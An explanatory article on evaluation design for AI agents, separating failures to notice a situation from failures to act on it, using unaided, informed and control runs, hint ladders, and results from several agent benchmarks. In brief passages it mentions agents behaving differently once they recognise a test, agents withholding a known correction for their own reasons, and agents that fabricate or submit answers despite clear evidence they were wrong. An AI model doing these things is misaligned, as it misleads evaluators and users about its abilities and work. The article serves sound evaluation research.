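# Separating situational awareness from task execution in AI agent evaluations

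## What it means to notice a situation and to act on it

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a file system, a browser or a database. Developers and outside evaluators test agents by setting them a task and scoring the result. Often the right result depends on a fact that the instructions leave out, for example that a tool has returned a faulty value, a file is out of date or a server has a security hole. In this field, a *situation* is such a fact, about the task, the environment or the agent itself, that changes what the agent should do. An agent can fail because it never noticed the situation, or because it noticed but could not do what the situation called for. Both failures usually produce the same score, so evaluators need special test designs to tell them apart.

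Suppose an agent orders parts for a repair workshop. It queries the stock database for the number of brake pads left, and the database returns 4,000. A spreadsheet in the same folder shows that the shelf holds at most 400. The agent copies the 4,000 into its report and orders nothing, and a week later the workshop runs out. An automatic grader compares the order with the correct one and records a fail.

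Several different sequences of events could have produced that record. The agent may never have opened the spreadsheet. It may have opened the file but not taken the line about shelf space into account, or read both numbers and concluded that the workshop must have rented a second store. It may have recognised the error but not known where else to find a true count, or known where to look but written a query that returned nothing. Or it may have recognised the error and been able to correct it, but left the number alone because its instructions were to report whatever the database returns. A developer who wants to repair the agent needs to know which of these happened, and can't tell from the grade.

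### From evidence to result

The histories differ in where a chain of five links breaks:

1. The agent encounters the evidence. The spreadsheet's text enters the model's input.
2. It registers the evidence: the line about shelf space has some effect on what the model does next.
3. It interprets the evidence, working out that 4,000 cannot be right and that the order depends on it.
4. It chooses a response, such as recounting from the delivery records or asking a person.
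5. It carries the response out.

*Noticing* covers registering and interpreting: the agent takes in the situation and grasps that it matters for the task. *Execution* covers choosing the right response and carrying it out once the agent knows the situation. Encountering the evidence comes before both, since an agent that never opens the file has nothing to notice. (Whether that counts against the agent depends on whether a careful worker would have opened it.)

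It is easy to assume that a language model has registered information when it has only encountered it. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context, the text from which it computes its next step. A log of the run will therefore show that the line about shelf space was there, but not whether it affected the model's computation.

An agent can also notice something without reporting it. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter brushed against one string, as if by accident, and set it swinging. Many people then worked out that they could weight one string and swing it like a pendulum, but few said they had used the hint. Their accounts were a poor guide to whether they had used it, and an agent's written reasoning may be too.

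Counting interpretation as part of noticing is a convention, and it is open to dispute. An agent that reads "400 at most" and draws nothing from it is arguably not aware of the problem in any useful sense, which is a reason to include interpretation. But interpretation takes subject knowledge and reasoning, which the agent also needs for its response. An agent that doesn't know how workshops store parts will not find 4,000 brake pads odd, however carefully it reads. If the evaluator then tells it "the stock figure is wrong", the evaluator is both directing its attention and supplying the inference it couldn't make. The convention is workable because the evaluator can usually state the missing conclusion in a sentence and see what the agent does next, but some of the failures it classes as failures to notice are really failures of knowledge.

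Willingness is a separate condition. An agent can notice the wrong value, know how to correct it and still leave it alone, because its instructions seem to forbid the correction or, in some tests, because it has its own reasons not to make it. Telling such an agent about the problem does not change what it does, so its behavior looks the same as that of an agent that lacks the skill.

### Two senses of situational awareness

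*Situational awareness* means knowledge of one's current circumstances. In writing about AI, it can mean awareness of the task environment, such as knowing that the stock figure is wrong, the file is stale, or another process is writing to the same folder. It can also mean a model's awareness of itself, which includes knowing that it is a language model, what it can affect from where it runs, and whether anyone is testing it. Recognising a test as a test is called *evaluation awareness*.

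An agent may be good at recognizing its own situation but bad at noticing faults in its task, or the reverse. A model can correctly answer questions about its developer and training and still pass on a stock figure of 4,000 that is ten times what the shelf holds. Nearly everyone wants an agent to spot a faulty tool, but an agent that spots the test may behave differently from how it would in use, which makes the result less valuable. The two kinds of noticing overlap in practice because evaluators often plant the faults. The wrong stock figure is evidence of a broken database, and also some evidence that somebody is watching how the agent responds.

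### Endsley's model of situation awareness

Aviation researchers needed to separate situation awareness from flying skill long before anyone tested AI agents. A crew can fly a sound aircraft with good technique into a hillside they do not know is there, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. More practice at the controls would not save a crew that is wrong about where it is. In *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) attributed more than 35,000 deaths to such accidents between the 1920s and the end of the twentieth century, and named loss of situation awareness as one of the main causes.

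The standard account of situation awareness, from Endsley's (1995) *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, has three levels. Perception is taking in the relevant elements of the surroundings, such as the altimeter reading. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together, for instance that the aircraft is lower than the ridge ahead. Projection is foreseeing what follows, such as the aircraft reaching the ridge within a minute. The model describes awareness by its role in decision making. Awareness informs the decision to climb, but does not include that decision or the pull on the controls. Endsley identified attention and working memory as critical factors limiting awareness, and both are distinct from flying skill.

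Perception corresponds to registering and comprehension to interpreting, so Endsley's scheme counts the disputed link as part of awareness. Projection has no separate link in the agent's chain. In the workshop, it would be the step from "the figure is wrong" to "we will run out next week", which is part of understanding that the error matters.

Nguyen and colleagues object to inferring awareness from results, because an experienced operator may do well enough with a poor grasp of the situation, while a novice may understand it very well and still perform badly. Tracking where people look is also inconclusive, since a person can look straight at an instrument and fail to take in what it shows (the "look but do not see" problem). Similarly, a log can show that an agent opened the spreadsheet, but not that it took in the contents. Researchers have therefore tried to measure awareness directly,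 for example by freezing a flight simulator and questioning the pilot.

A recent experiment with people shows how far the parts of the chain can be separated. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 participants watch 24 changing numbers from four drones and click on any value that became critical. A briefing before each scene covered either most or few of the problems to come. Before and after each scene, participants marked which of the 24 values they expected to turn critical. The experimenters controlled what each person knew, checked that knowledge with questions, and recorded the clicks separately. They were studying how people understand incomplete alerts, but the same three steps would also work for testing an agent.

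### The story that people did not think to use

The closest precedent for telling an agent about its situation comes from research on analogy. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Few people find it unaided; in one experiment, 4 of 50 (8%) did.

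Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will go off under a large force but not under a small one, so he splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive at the same time. The same strategy solves the medical puzzle.

In the fourth experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, in what they took to be a test of recall, and then tried the tumour puzzle. The instructions for 12 of them included one extra sentence, which said that one of the stories might give them a hint. Eleven of these 12 (92%) found the solution, compared with 3 of the 15 (20%) who did not get the sentence. The groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so memory does not explain the gap. Twelve of the 15 said afterwards that it had not occurred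 to them to use the stories. They had the knowledge and, judging by the other group, could have applied it.

The same paper has evidence on execution. In the second experiment, everybody who read a story was told that it might help and could look back at it while working. Of those who read the fortress story, 76% produced at least a partial version of the solution. The figure was 49% in a second group, who read about a general who splits up his troops in the same way, but for a parade that the whole country has to see. Neither group had to discover that its story was relevant, but the parade story was harder to apply to the tumour.

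The fifth experiment tested the same people before and after the hint. Of 37 students who read the fortress story, 16 solved the puzzle before the hint (two of them before reading the story), 12 solved it only after the hint, and 9 never solved it. A score without the hint would have counted the last two groups together as 21 failures.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested ways to get people to notice a story's relevance more often. With a single story, neither summarising it nor adding a statement or diagram of the underlying principle helped much. Two stories worked better, and the better people described what the two had in common, the more likely they were to solve the puzzle. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put typical success rates across the 1980 and 1983 papers at about 75% with the hint,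 30% before it and 10% with no story. Subtracting the 10% from the 30% leaves only about 20% who found and used the story by themselves. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus concluded that people had stored the story but failed to access it. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

The hint does not help everyone, though. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) gave 77 students either two useful stories or one useful and one irrelevant story, and asked half of them to write down how the two stories were alike. Everyone tried the tumour puzzle before and after the hint.

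| Stories read | Asked to compare them? | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two useful | Yes | 47% | 68% |
| Two useful | No | 16% | 74% |
| One useful, one irrelevant | Yes | 16% | 53% |
| One useful, one irrelevant | No | 25% | 30% |

Without the hint, the second group looks slightly worse than the last one (3 people out of 19 against 5 out of 20). After the hint, it is far ahead, 14 against 6. Overlooking the story was mostly not the last group's problem. Catrambone and Holyoak suspected that these students had not worked through it enough to use it even when somebody pointed to it. The groups are small, but evaluators of agents should worry about the same pattern, where two systems have similar low scores but one would succeed with a one-sentence hint.

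It is harder to tell how much the hint does. The usual interpretation, stated by Novick and Holyoak (1991), is that people do better with the hint because they struggle to retrieve the earlier material on their own. But the hint also narrowed the search. As Gick and Holyoak noted in 1980, people who knew that one of three stories would help could try each in turn, which nobody can do with everything they have ever read. The hint may also have led people to think about the story more abstractly, which is already part of solving the puzzle. Holyoak and Koh point out that choosing a story as relevant may itself require matching some of its parts to the problem, in which case noticing includes some of the work of execution.

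### Why the difference matters

The two failures call for different repairs. If the ordering agent overlooks the spreadsheet but handles the error well once it is pointed out, a developer can add an instruction to check stock figures against shelf space, or write a small program that raises an alarm. If the agent detects that the figure is wrong but cannot work out the right one, an alarm won't help. The agent needs better tools or more skill, or a person has to take over. Training can also improve noticing. In their later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got people to use the stories unprompted, even after a week and in a new setting, by giving them three stories with detailed questions about each and slightly rewording the puzzle.

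The two kinds of failure also carry different risks, especially when the ability under test is dangerous. Suppose an agent fails to break into a server. If it could not exploit the flaw even after being told about it, the failure is evidence that it lacks the skill, which is at least mildly reassuring. If it only overlooked the flaw, any user who knows about the flaw can point it out, and so can a scanner that lists known flaws. The next model may also read its inputs more carefully and need no help. A low unaided score can therefore hide an ability the agent already has, much as Gick and Holyoak's students went from 20% to 92% after a one-sentence hint that taught them nothing new about rays or armies.

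In ordinary work, the worry is instead an agent that executes well but notices badly. Like the crew above the hidden hillside, it is acting on a false premise, and better execution takes it further before anyone intervenes. A clumsy version of the ordering agent might stall on its first bad query and prompt someone to check. A more capable one would turn the 4,000 into a tidy report, cancel the standing order with the supplier and move on to the next part.

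## Comparing unaided, informed and control runs

The smallest experiment that can separate the two failures gives the agent the same task under three conditions. In the *unaided run*, the agent must notice the situation by itself. In the *informed run*, the evaluator tells it about the situation but not how to respond. In the *control run*, the situation is absent. For the ordering agent, the unaided run is the brake-pad task described earlier, with its false stock figure of 4,000. The informed run adds one sentence to the instructions, "The database's figure for brake pads is wrong", and leaves the agent to find a true count and place the order. In the control run, the database returns the correct figure, 140, and the agent should use that figure to place its order.

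Suppose the agent gets the order right in 2 of 20 unaided runs and 17 of 20 informed runs. It rarely spots a wrong stock figure on its own but can usually deal with one when told about it. Gick and Holyoak made the same comparison by telling only some students that a story might help. Evaluators can add conditions with intermediate hints, but these two are enough for a first diagnosis.

Everything else has to stay the same across the runs: the model, its tools, its budget of steps or time, the grader, and the *harness*, which is the program that assembles the model's context and carries out its tool calls. The harness is easy to overlook. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete versions, which left part of the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing. The same change of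 harness raised one model's success rate and lowered another's, so the paper compared incomplete versions only with the complete version of the same task, run with the same model and harness.

The grader also has to check whether agents obeyed the constraints. When Huang and colleagues made the constraints vague or removed them, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that obeyed the intended constraints fell by 73 points. A grader that inspected only the finished product would have missed nearly all of the second drop.

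Small changes in wording can affect an agent's behavior more than a hint does. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked ten models whether an agent should take a proposed action, such as deleting a file, or check with the user first, and put the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. Changing only the format shifted how often a model chose to act by 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. It is therefore safer to create the informed run by adding a sentence to the unaided instructions than by rewriting them. The informed run should also have the agent carry out the task with tools, rather than ask it what it would do. Every model Pochampally tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

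### The four patterns

The success rate in each of the two conditions can be low or high, which gives four possible results. Each result has a natural interpretation and at least one alternative.

| Unaided | Informed | Natural reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The agent can respond but does not notice | It had noticed, and the hint gave it permission or part of the solution |
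| Low | Low | The agent cannot carry out the response | It did not understand or believe the hint |
| High | High | The agent notices and responds well | It would do the same thing if the situation were absent |
| High | Low | The hint gets in the agent's way | Chance, in a small number of runs |

Most evaluators hope to find a low unaided score and a high informed one, because an alarm might then be enough to fix the problem. But an agent that noticed the error and copied it because its instructions said to could produce the same scores, since a user who says the figure is wrong is also giving it permission to depart from those instructions. The hint may also supply part of the response, a problem known as *leakage*. Pochampally found that three models almost perfectly followed explicit rules about when to ask, with balanced accuracy of 97% to 100%. This is good evidence that the models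 can apply a rule, but weaker evidence of what they would do if told only that a deletion was permanent, because a rule also specifies the response.

If both scores are low, the evaluator should look at what changed after the hint. If the agent starts looking for another count but writes a broken query, it has an execution problem. If it carries on as before, it may not have connected "the figure is wrong" with the number it was about to use, or it may trust the database more than the user. In that case, the low informed score is only weak evidence about whether the agent could find a true count.

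High scores on both the unaided and informed runs don't establish that an agent has situational awareness. An agent that recounts every part it orders will also catch the bad figure without having noticed anything about it, and only the control run can reveal this habit.

The last pattern, where the agent does worse with the hint, has plausible causes. For example, an agent told that the figure is wrong may spend its whole budget auditing the database and never place the order. But small samples can also produce the pattern by chance. If an agent has a 60% success rate in both conditions and is run five times in each, it will have at least two more successes unaided than with the hint about one time in six. Evaluators should repeat the runs before they try to explain the result.

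Intermediate scores often average tasks the agent usually completes with tasks it usually fails. An informed success rate of 50% could mean that the agent completes every task half the time, or that it always completes half the tasks and never the others. Comparing the conditions task by task before averaging helps distinguish these cases.

### Building a fair situation

These readings mean little if the situation is unfair. The agent must be able to reach the evidence with its tools and within its budget, and a careful worker must have some reason to look there. The grader in *AM-Bench*, by contrast, enforces constraints even in versions where the evaluators deleted them from the request. This measures how much an incomplete request harms the user, but not whether the agent notices what it should, because the agent has no way to find the missing rule.

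Logs can show whether the evidence was reachable in practice. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and stop or ask on the other, for example because a tool has failed or two records conflict. On tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, the evidence had already appeared in a tool result in 74% of the failures, though the agents may not have taken it in.

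The task must also be solvable once the agent knows the situation, and people should agree on the solution. Pochampally had three annotators label 156 scenarios independently. When two of them agreed, the third chose the same label only 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the annotator. Where people disagree about whether to ask or act, a response scored as an error may be a defensible judgment.

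The clue should appear only in the evidence. A file named `stock_corrected.csv` alerts the agent, and so does an instruction to "double-check all figures". Tool descriptions and error messages can do the same. Huang and colleagues compared all of these between versions of each task and kept their notes on the changes outside the agent's workspace.

The control should differ from the unaided run in only one respect, which is hard to achieve. *DelegationBench* has 24 pairs of scenarios that are supposed to differ only in what is at stake or in whether the action can be undone. A review found that 13 of the pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those pairs reduced the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting from 41.7 points to 12.0, but increased it to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

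Three kinds of check catch most of these faults:

- *Scripted solvers.* A short program carries out the intended steps with the agent's own tools. Liu and colleagues replayed a scripted solution for the version of each task in which the agent should act, and threw out the pair if the script failed. It is worth writing a naive script too. In the workshop, a script that copies the database figure should pass the control run and fail the unaided one.
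- *Human attempts.* Somebody who did not build the task tries it with the same tools and no hint. If skilled people never find the fault, it is too obscure, and if they spot it from the list of files, it is too obvious. Liu and colleagues had three people rate 100 pairs, and each judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. Rating a task is easier than doing it, however, and a reviewer who knows where the fault lies may not realise that nobody else could find it.
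- *Leak tests.* The evaluator deletes the evidence and leaves everything else alone. If agents still report the fault, something else is giving it away. The reverse also happens: as *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks, acknowledges, an agent may recover what is missing by exploring, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. Its remedy is to run each task repeatedly, compare where the agents end up, and class the gaps that they can fill by themselves as benign.

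### HiL-Bench: coding and database tasks with missing information

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) applied much of this to cases where the instructions have a gap that only a person can fill. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They took 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents modify real software projects, and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents answer questions by writing SQL queries.

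Annotators then put three to five gaps, which the benchmark calls blockers, into each task, for a total of 1,131 blockers. In 42% of them, a needed value is missing. For example, one database question asks about "quick pit stops", but no document states what time counts as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

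Each gap must be realistic, block a correct solution, have one exact answer, be hard to guess, be independent of the other gaps and arise naturally from the task. Its answer must not appear in anything the agent can read. Annotators could not use placeholders such as "TODO" or remove a value that an experienced programmer would guess, like three retries or port 8080. They also compressed each software project's history so that the agent could not recover the old version.

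The agent can get the missing answers through a tool called `ask_human`. The tool uses another language model to compare the agent's question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

Most of the gaps become visible only as the work proceeds. For example, "quick pit stops" seems clear in the question, and the agent must search the database and the notes on business terms to learn that nobody has defined it. Trinh and colleagues checked this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the asking tool without access to the database. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. Detection fell least for contradictions, probably because the conflicting statements often appear next to each other in the question. Placing gaps where they emerge during the work also prevents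 an agent from relying on a standard list of questions asked before it starts.

Two figures describe the agent's questions. *Recall* is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking, and *precision* is the share of its questions that target a real gap. The benchmark combines them in a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

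The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

In the results below, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. "Complete" means it received all the missing answers at the start, and "must ask" means it started without them but had the tool to ask for them.

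| Model | Tasks | Complete | Must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
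| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The agents fail in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task. More than half of its questions were relevant, but it didn't ask about most of the gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and found far more of the gaps, but wasted most of its questions. Among a larger set of models, GPT-5.5 did best overall, passing 32% of the coding tasks and 27% of the database tasks, with a combined Ask-F1 of 53%.

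Scores fall sharply from the "complete" column to the "must ask" column, but three features of the design inflate the drop or make it harder to interpret. One is that Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that strong models could solve about 85% of the time with complete information and at most 5% of the time with gaps and no way to ask. Both checks are sensible, but together they guarantee roughly the same drop for any agent that does not ask. The drop therefore doesn't measure how often agents fail for this reason in ordinary work.

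The scoring also lowers pass rates, because a task counts as passed only if the agent closes every gap. An agent that finds each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, will find all four in 13% of its runs, and will do so at least once in three attempts on about a third of tasks. Opus 4.6 did about that well on the database tasks, so a fairly good rate of finding gaps can look like a collapse in performance.

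A more serious problem for this comparison is that the runs with complete information in *HiL-Bench* give the agent the definition of a quick pit stop. An informed run would only tell the agent that nobody has defined the term, so it would still have to ask. The drop therefore combines failures to notice a gap with failures to ask about it, or to ask precisely enough for the tool to respond. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs, and some of them do look like failures to act. The sorting model classed 20 of Opus 4.6's failed runs on database tasks, with the asking tool available, as pursuing the wrong goal or making things up. In 8 of those, the agent submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

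An agent that asks nothing may still have noticed the gap and chosen an interpretation. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts replies by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having recognised a problem. *HiL-Bench*'s recall figure does not distinguish between the last two.

### Does stronger guidance to ask help?

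The agents in these tests already had some encouragement to ask questions. According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, their standing instructions tell them that a knowledgeable colleague is available and to ask about anything they can't resolve from the environment. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested commercial harnesses and much firmer guidance.

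With default settings, agents still rarely asked the user questions. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity (the coding harnesses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) all include a tool for doing so, but the harness sometimes discouraged or blocked its use once the agent had started to write code. The harness caused this failure, but it would have been wrongly attributed to the model in a test that varied both together.

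Trinh and colleagues then added detailed advice on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the standing instructions and supplied a custom asking tool. The share of tasks passed rose from 7% to 53% for Codex running GPT-5.5, and from 3% to 15% for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. Codex responded to blunt wording ("you will fail this task if you do not ask") and asked almost ten times as many questions. Claude Code responded less to orders and improved more when the instructions no longer let it infer answers from the existing code. Advice that helped one harness could make another perform worse, and every agent still scored well below its result with complete information.

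The guidance did not identify any particular gap, so the rise for Codex suggests that much of its earlier failure came from reluctance to ask or from not looking. It also suggests that Codex could recognise many of the gaps once it had a reason to. But the firm wording is a clue, because an agent told that it will fail unless it asks can infer that something is missing.

### Why control runs are needed

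Every task in *HiL-Bench* has at least three gaps, so the agent is always right to ask. Precision penalises questions that don't address a gap, but Trinh and colleagues report no runs where the agent could ask questions and already had all the information it needed. Without such runs, we can't tell whether the improved Codex had become better at recognising gaps or would now interrupt its user over a clear request.

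*AgentAbstain* scores tasks in pairs so that an agent can't do well by always acting or always refusing. The agent earns credit for a pair only if it acts in the task where it should act and holds back in the one where it should not. Either strategy therefore scores zero. Acting at random with probability *p* succeeds on a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The control tasks, where nothing was wrong, change the ranking. Opus 4.7 held back correctly in 79.0% of the tasks that called for it, against 65.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so on those tasks alone it looks much more observant. But it completed only 76.5% of the control tasks, against 90.5% for Gemini. When the tasks are scored in pairs, the two models are level, at 59.4% and 59.5%. Opus's lead in holding back is therefore not enough to show that it notices problems better. The tie does not prove that Opus was merely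 more suspicious either, because some of its failures on the control tasks may be execution errors.

A keyword rule can do well on an unbalanced score without any understanding of the scenarios. Pochampally wrote such a rule after looking through *DelegationBench*. It requests information if certain phrases appear, otherwise asks permission if the text contains one of 14 risky words, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the human annotators on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But when one relevant fact in a scenario changed, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded to the change in 46% to 71% of them.

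Control runs also show whether a hint does harm. The evaluator can put a sentence such as "the stock figures may contain errors" before the workshop task when the database is correct. If the agent then rejects the true count of 140 and orders brake pads that the workshop doesn't need, the hint has caused an error, even though it helps when the database is wrong.

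## How a hint ladder is built

A *hint ladder* extends the comparison between unaided and informed runs. The evaluator writes several versions of one task, each giving the agent more information than the last, and records the success rate on each version, or *rung*. A ladder can show how much of the hint the agent needed, as well as whether the hint helped, which a single informed run can already show. Some security tests use a similar scale, from giving the agent only the target to giving it a full description of the flaw.

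### One task on seven rungs

Suppose an agent manages the calendar and email of a user in New York. In January, the user writes, "Please book a half-hour call with Dana on Thursday, between 1 and 4 pm, and email her the time." The agent looks up Thursday's appointments with its calendar tool, which returns a budget review from 15:00 to 16:00 and a dentist's appointment from 18:00 to 20:00.

The tool has a fault. It returns times in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, and it doesn't label them. The budget review is really at 10 am, and the dentist's appointment runs from 1 to 3 pm. The evidence is in the mailbox, where the dentist's confirmation, directly below Dana's last message, gives the time as 1 pm. (The tool that creates new events works correctly and takes New York time.)

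An agent that takes the calendar at face value will book the call between 1 and 3 pm, during the dentist's appointment. The only free hour is from 3 to 4 pm, which looks busy on the calendar. The evaluator chose the appointments to leave so little free time that a careless agent would be unlikely to pick a free slot by luck.

Each rung adds one sentence to the request and keeps the sentences from the rungs below it.

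| Rung | What it adds | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A general reminder | "Please check everything carefully before you book." |
| 2 | Where to look | "Read the dentist's email as well as the calendar." |
| 3 | The fact | "The calendar tool is returning times in UTC." |
| 4 | Why it matters | "So the hours that look free on Thursday may not be." |
| 5 | The response | "Convert the appointments to New York time before you choose a slot." |
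| 6 | The steps | "Subtract five hours from each start and end time, cross out those hours, and book a half-hour that is left between 1 and 4 pm." |

Rungs 1 to 4 help the agent with noticing. Rungs 1 and 2 lead it to the evidence, and rungs 3 and 4 supply the interpretation. Rung 5 is the first to help openly with execution, which starts with choosing a response. An informed run corresponds to rung 3 or 4.

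This boundary is sharper in some tasks than in others. An agent that knows the times are in UTC hardly needs to be told to convert them, so rung 3 already reveals most of rung 5 (a case of leakage). "The database's figure for brake pads is wrong" reveals much less, because the agent could respond by recounting, checking deliveries or asking someone. Where two neighbouring rungs give nearly the same information, the evaluator may as well merge them.

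### What a jump at each rung suggests

If success rises sharply from one rung to the next, the added sentence probably supplied something the agent lacked:

- **Rung 1:** The agent could do the whole task but does not check its inputs unless somebody asks it to. A standing instruction might be enough to fix this.
- **Rung 2:** It had not opened the email, or had not taken it in, but could work out the rest once it looked.
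- **Rung 3:** Reading both sources was not enough. The agent did not infer from a five-hour discrepancy that the calendar was using another time zone.
- **Rung 4:** It accepted that the times were in UTC but did not connect this with the slot it was about to choose.
- **Rung 5:** It understood the problem and responded in some other way, perhaps by telling the user that the calendar was broken and stopping there. It may also have thought that it wasn't allowed to depart from the calendar.
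- **Rung 6:** It had the right plan and carried it out badly, for example by adding five hours instead of subtracting them.

If the agent still fails at rung 6, the evaluator should check the task for faults before drawing conclusions about awareness. The booking tool may be rejecting valid requests, or the step limit may be too low.

Two agents might each succeed in 2 of 20 unaided runs and 18 of 20 runs at rung 4, but one reaches 16 successes at rung 1, while the other stays at 3 until rung 3. An experiment with only unaided and informed runs would lead to the same diagnosis for both. The ladder shows that the first agent needs a reminder, while the second needs a person or program to detect the fault for it.

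### Keeping a hint on its rung

A hint can easily reveal more than its rung allows. If rung 2 had read "Check whether the dentist's email gives the same time as the calendar", it would have suggested that the times differ, which is nearly what rung 3 reveals.

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, dealt with this problem in a language model that tutors university students in programming and has to help without solving the exercise. Its help comes in eight rungs. At H0 the tutor only encourages the student, at H1 it restates the problem, at H2 it points to the relevant concept or slide, and at H3 it asks a leading question about the next step. At H4 it describes the approach in words, at H5 it works through a different problem, at H6 it outlines the code with the key lines left blank, and at H7 it gives the full solution.

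Each rung is a defined value with rules that software can apply. For instance, H0 to H4 allow no code. Before each reply, an ordinary program sets the highest rung allowed based on the student's record. It doesn't use the student's message, so a student can't raise the limit by arguing for it. A second program removes forbidden code from the reply. Another language model checks risky replies against the limit, and a stronger model audits them afterwards.

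In the first test with scripted students, the auditor judged that only 54% of replies stayed within the limit. The true figure was about 77%, because half of the apparent breaches were the auditor's errors. It had not received the course material that the tutor was citing, so it rejected legitimate citations as unsupported. After repairs, compliance rose to 96% and finally to 100%.

Pisan found that the tutor obeyed the ban on code but told the student in words exactly which symbol was wrong, so a rule about the form of a hint had failed to control its content. For the calendar task, a better rule for rung 2 would let the hint name the email and the calendar but forbid any mention of time zones, a discrepancy or a fault. Someone who has not seen the rung numbers can then sort the finished hints into order, and any hint they place on the wrong rung needs rewriting. An evaluator also has to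 check for missing content, because a tutor may give less help than its limit allows, but a hint at rung 4 has to state why the fault matters.

The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each run had about two dozen turns, and a tutor that broke the limit on 12% of turns would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 24 without a breach. Pisan had also changed the tutor in response to failures in earlier runs with the same kinds of scripted student, which is a sensible way to improve it but means the final score is not an independent test.

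### Separate runs or hints in sequence

The evaluator can start a fresh run for every rung, or let the agent try the task and add hints in the same run until it succeeds. Gick and Holyoak's fifth experiment used the second method, and people attempted the tumour puzzle before and after the hint. This method needs fewer runs and shows how much help the agent needed each time it failed at first.

But each hint also gives the agent another attempt. If the agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding within two is 51%, even if the hint is useless. The agent also keeps its earlier work in its context and can infer from receiving a hint that its first answer was wrong. A hint ladder therefore needs at least a comparison group that receives only the message "Please try again."

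Sequential hints also make it misleading to compare success rates between rungs, because the agent gets each hint only on tasks it has already failed. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks unaided and then 10 of the remaining 40 with a reminder, its success rate is 60% unaided but 25% with the reminder, because only the harder tasks reached that rung.

Some training methods deliberately raise the level of help in this way. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a model stronger hints on a mathematics problem only when every attempt in a batch had failed. The model learns nothing from a batch with no successes, so they wanted just enough help to produce a mix of successes and failures. The hints were plans drawn from a reference solution, so they belong among the execution rungs. An evaluator who wants to compare rungs should instead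 run every task on every rung.

Separate runs avoid both problems but vary more, since two runs may already differ before the hint becomes relevant. One compromise is to save a run just before the agent chooses a slot, then continue copies of it with different hints. This keeps the earlier steps identical, but it can't test how a hint affects what the agent looks at before the save.

### Length, tone and placebos

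Adding a sentence to a prompt can change an agent's behavior regardless of the sentence's content, much as Pochampally's format changes did. In the calendar ladder, the higher rungs are longer, contain more commands and mention the calendar more often. Any of these differences could produce a jump.

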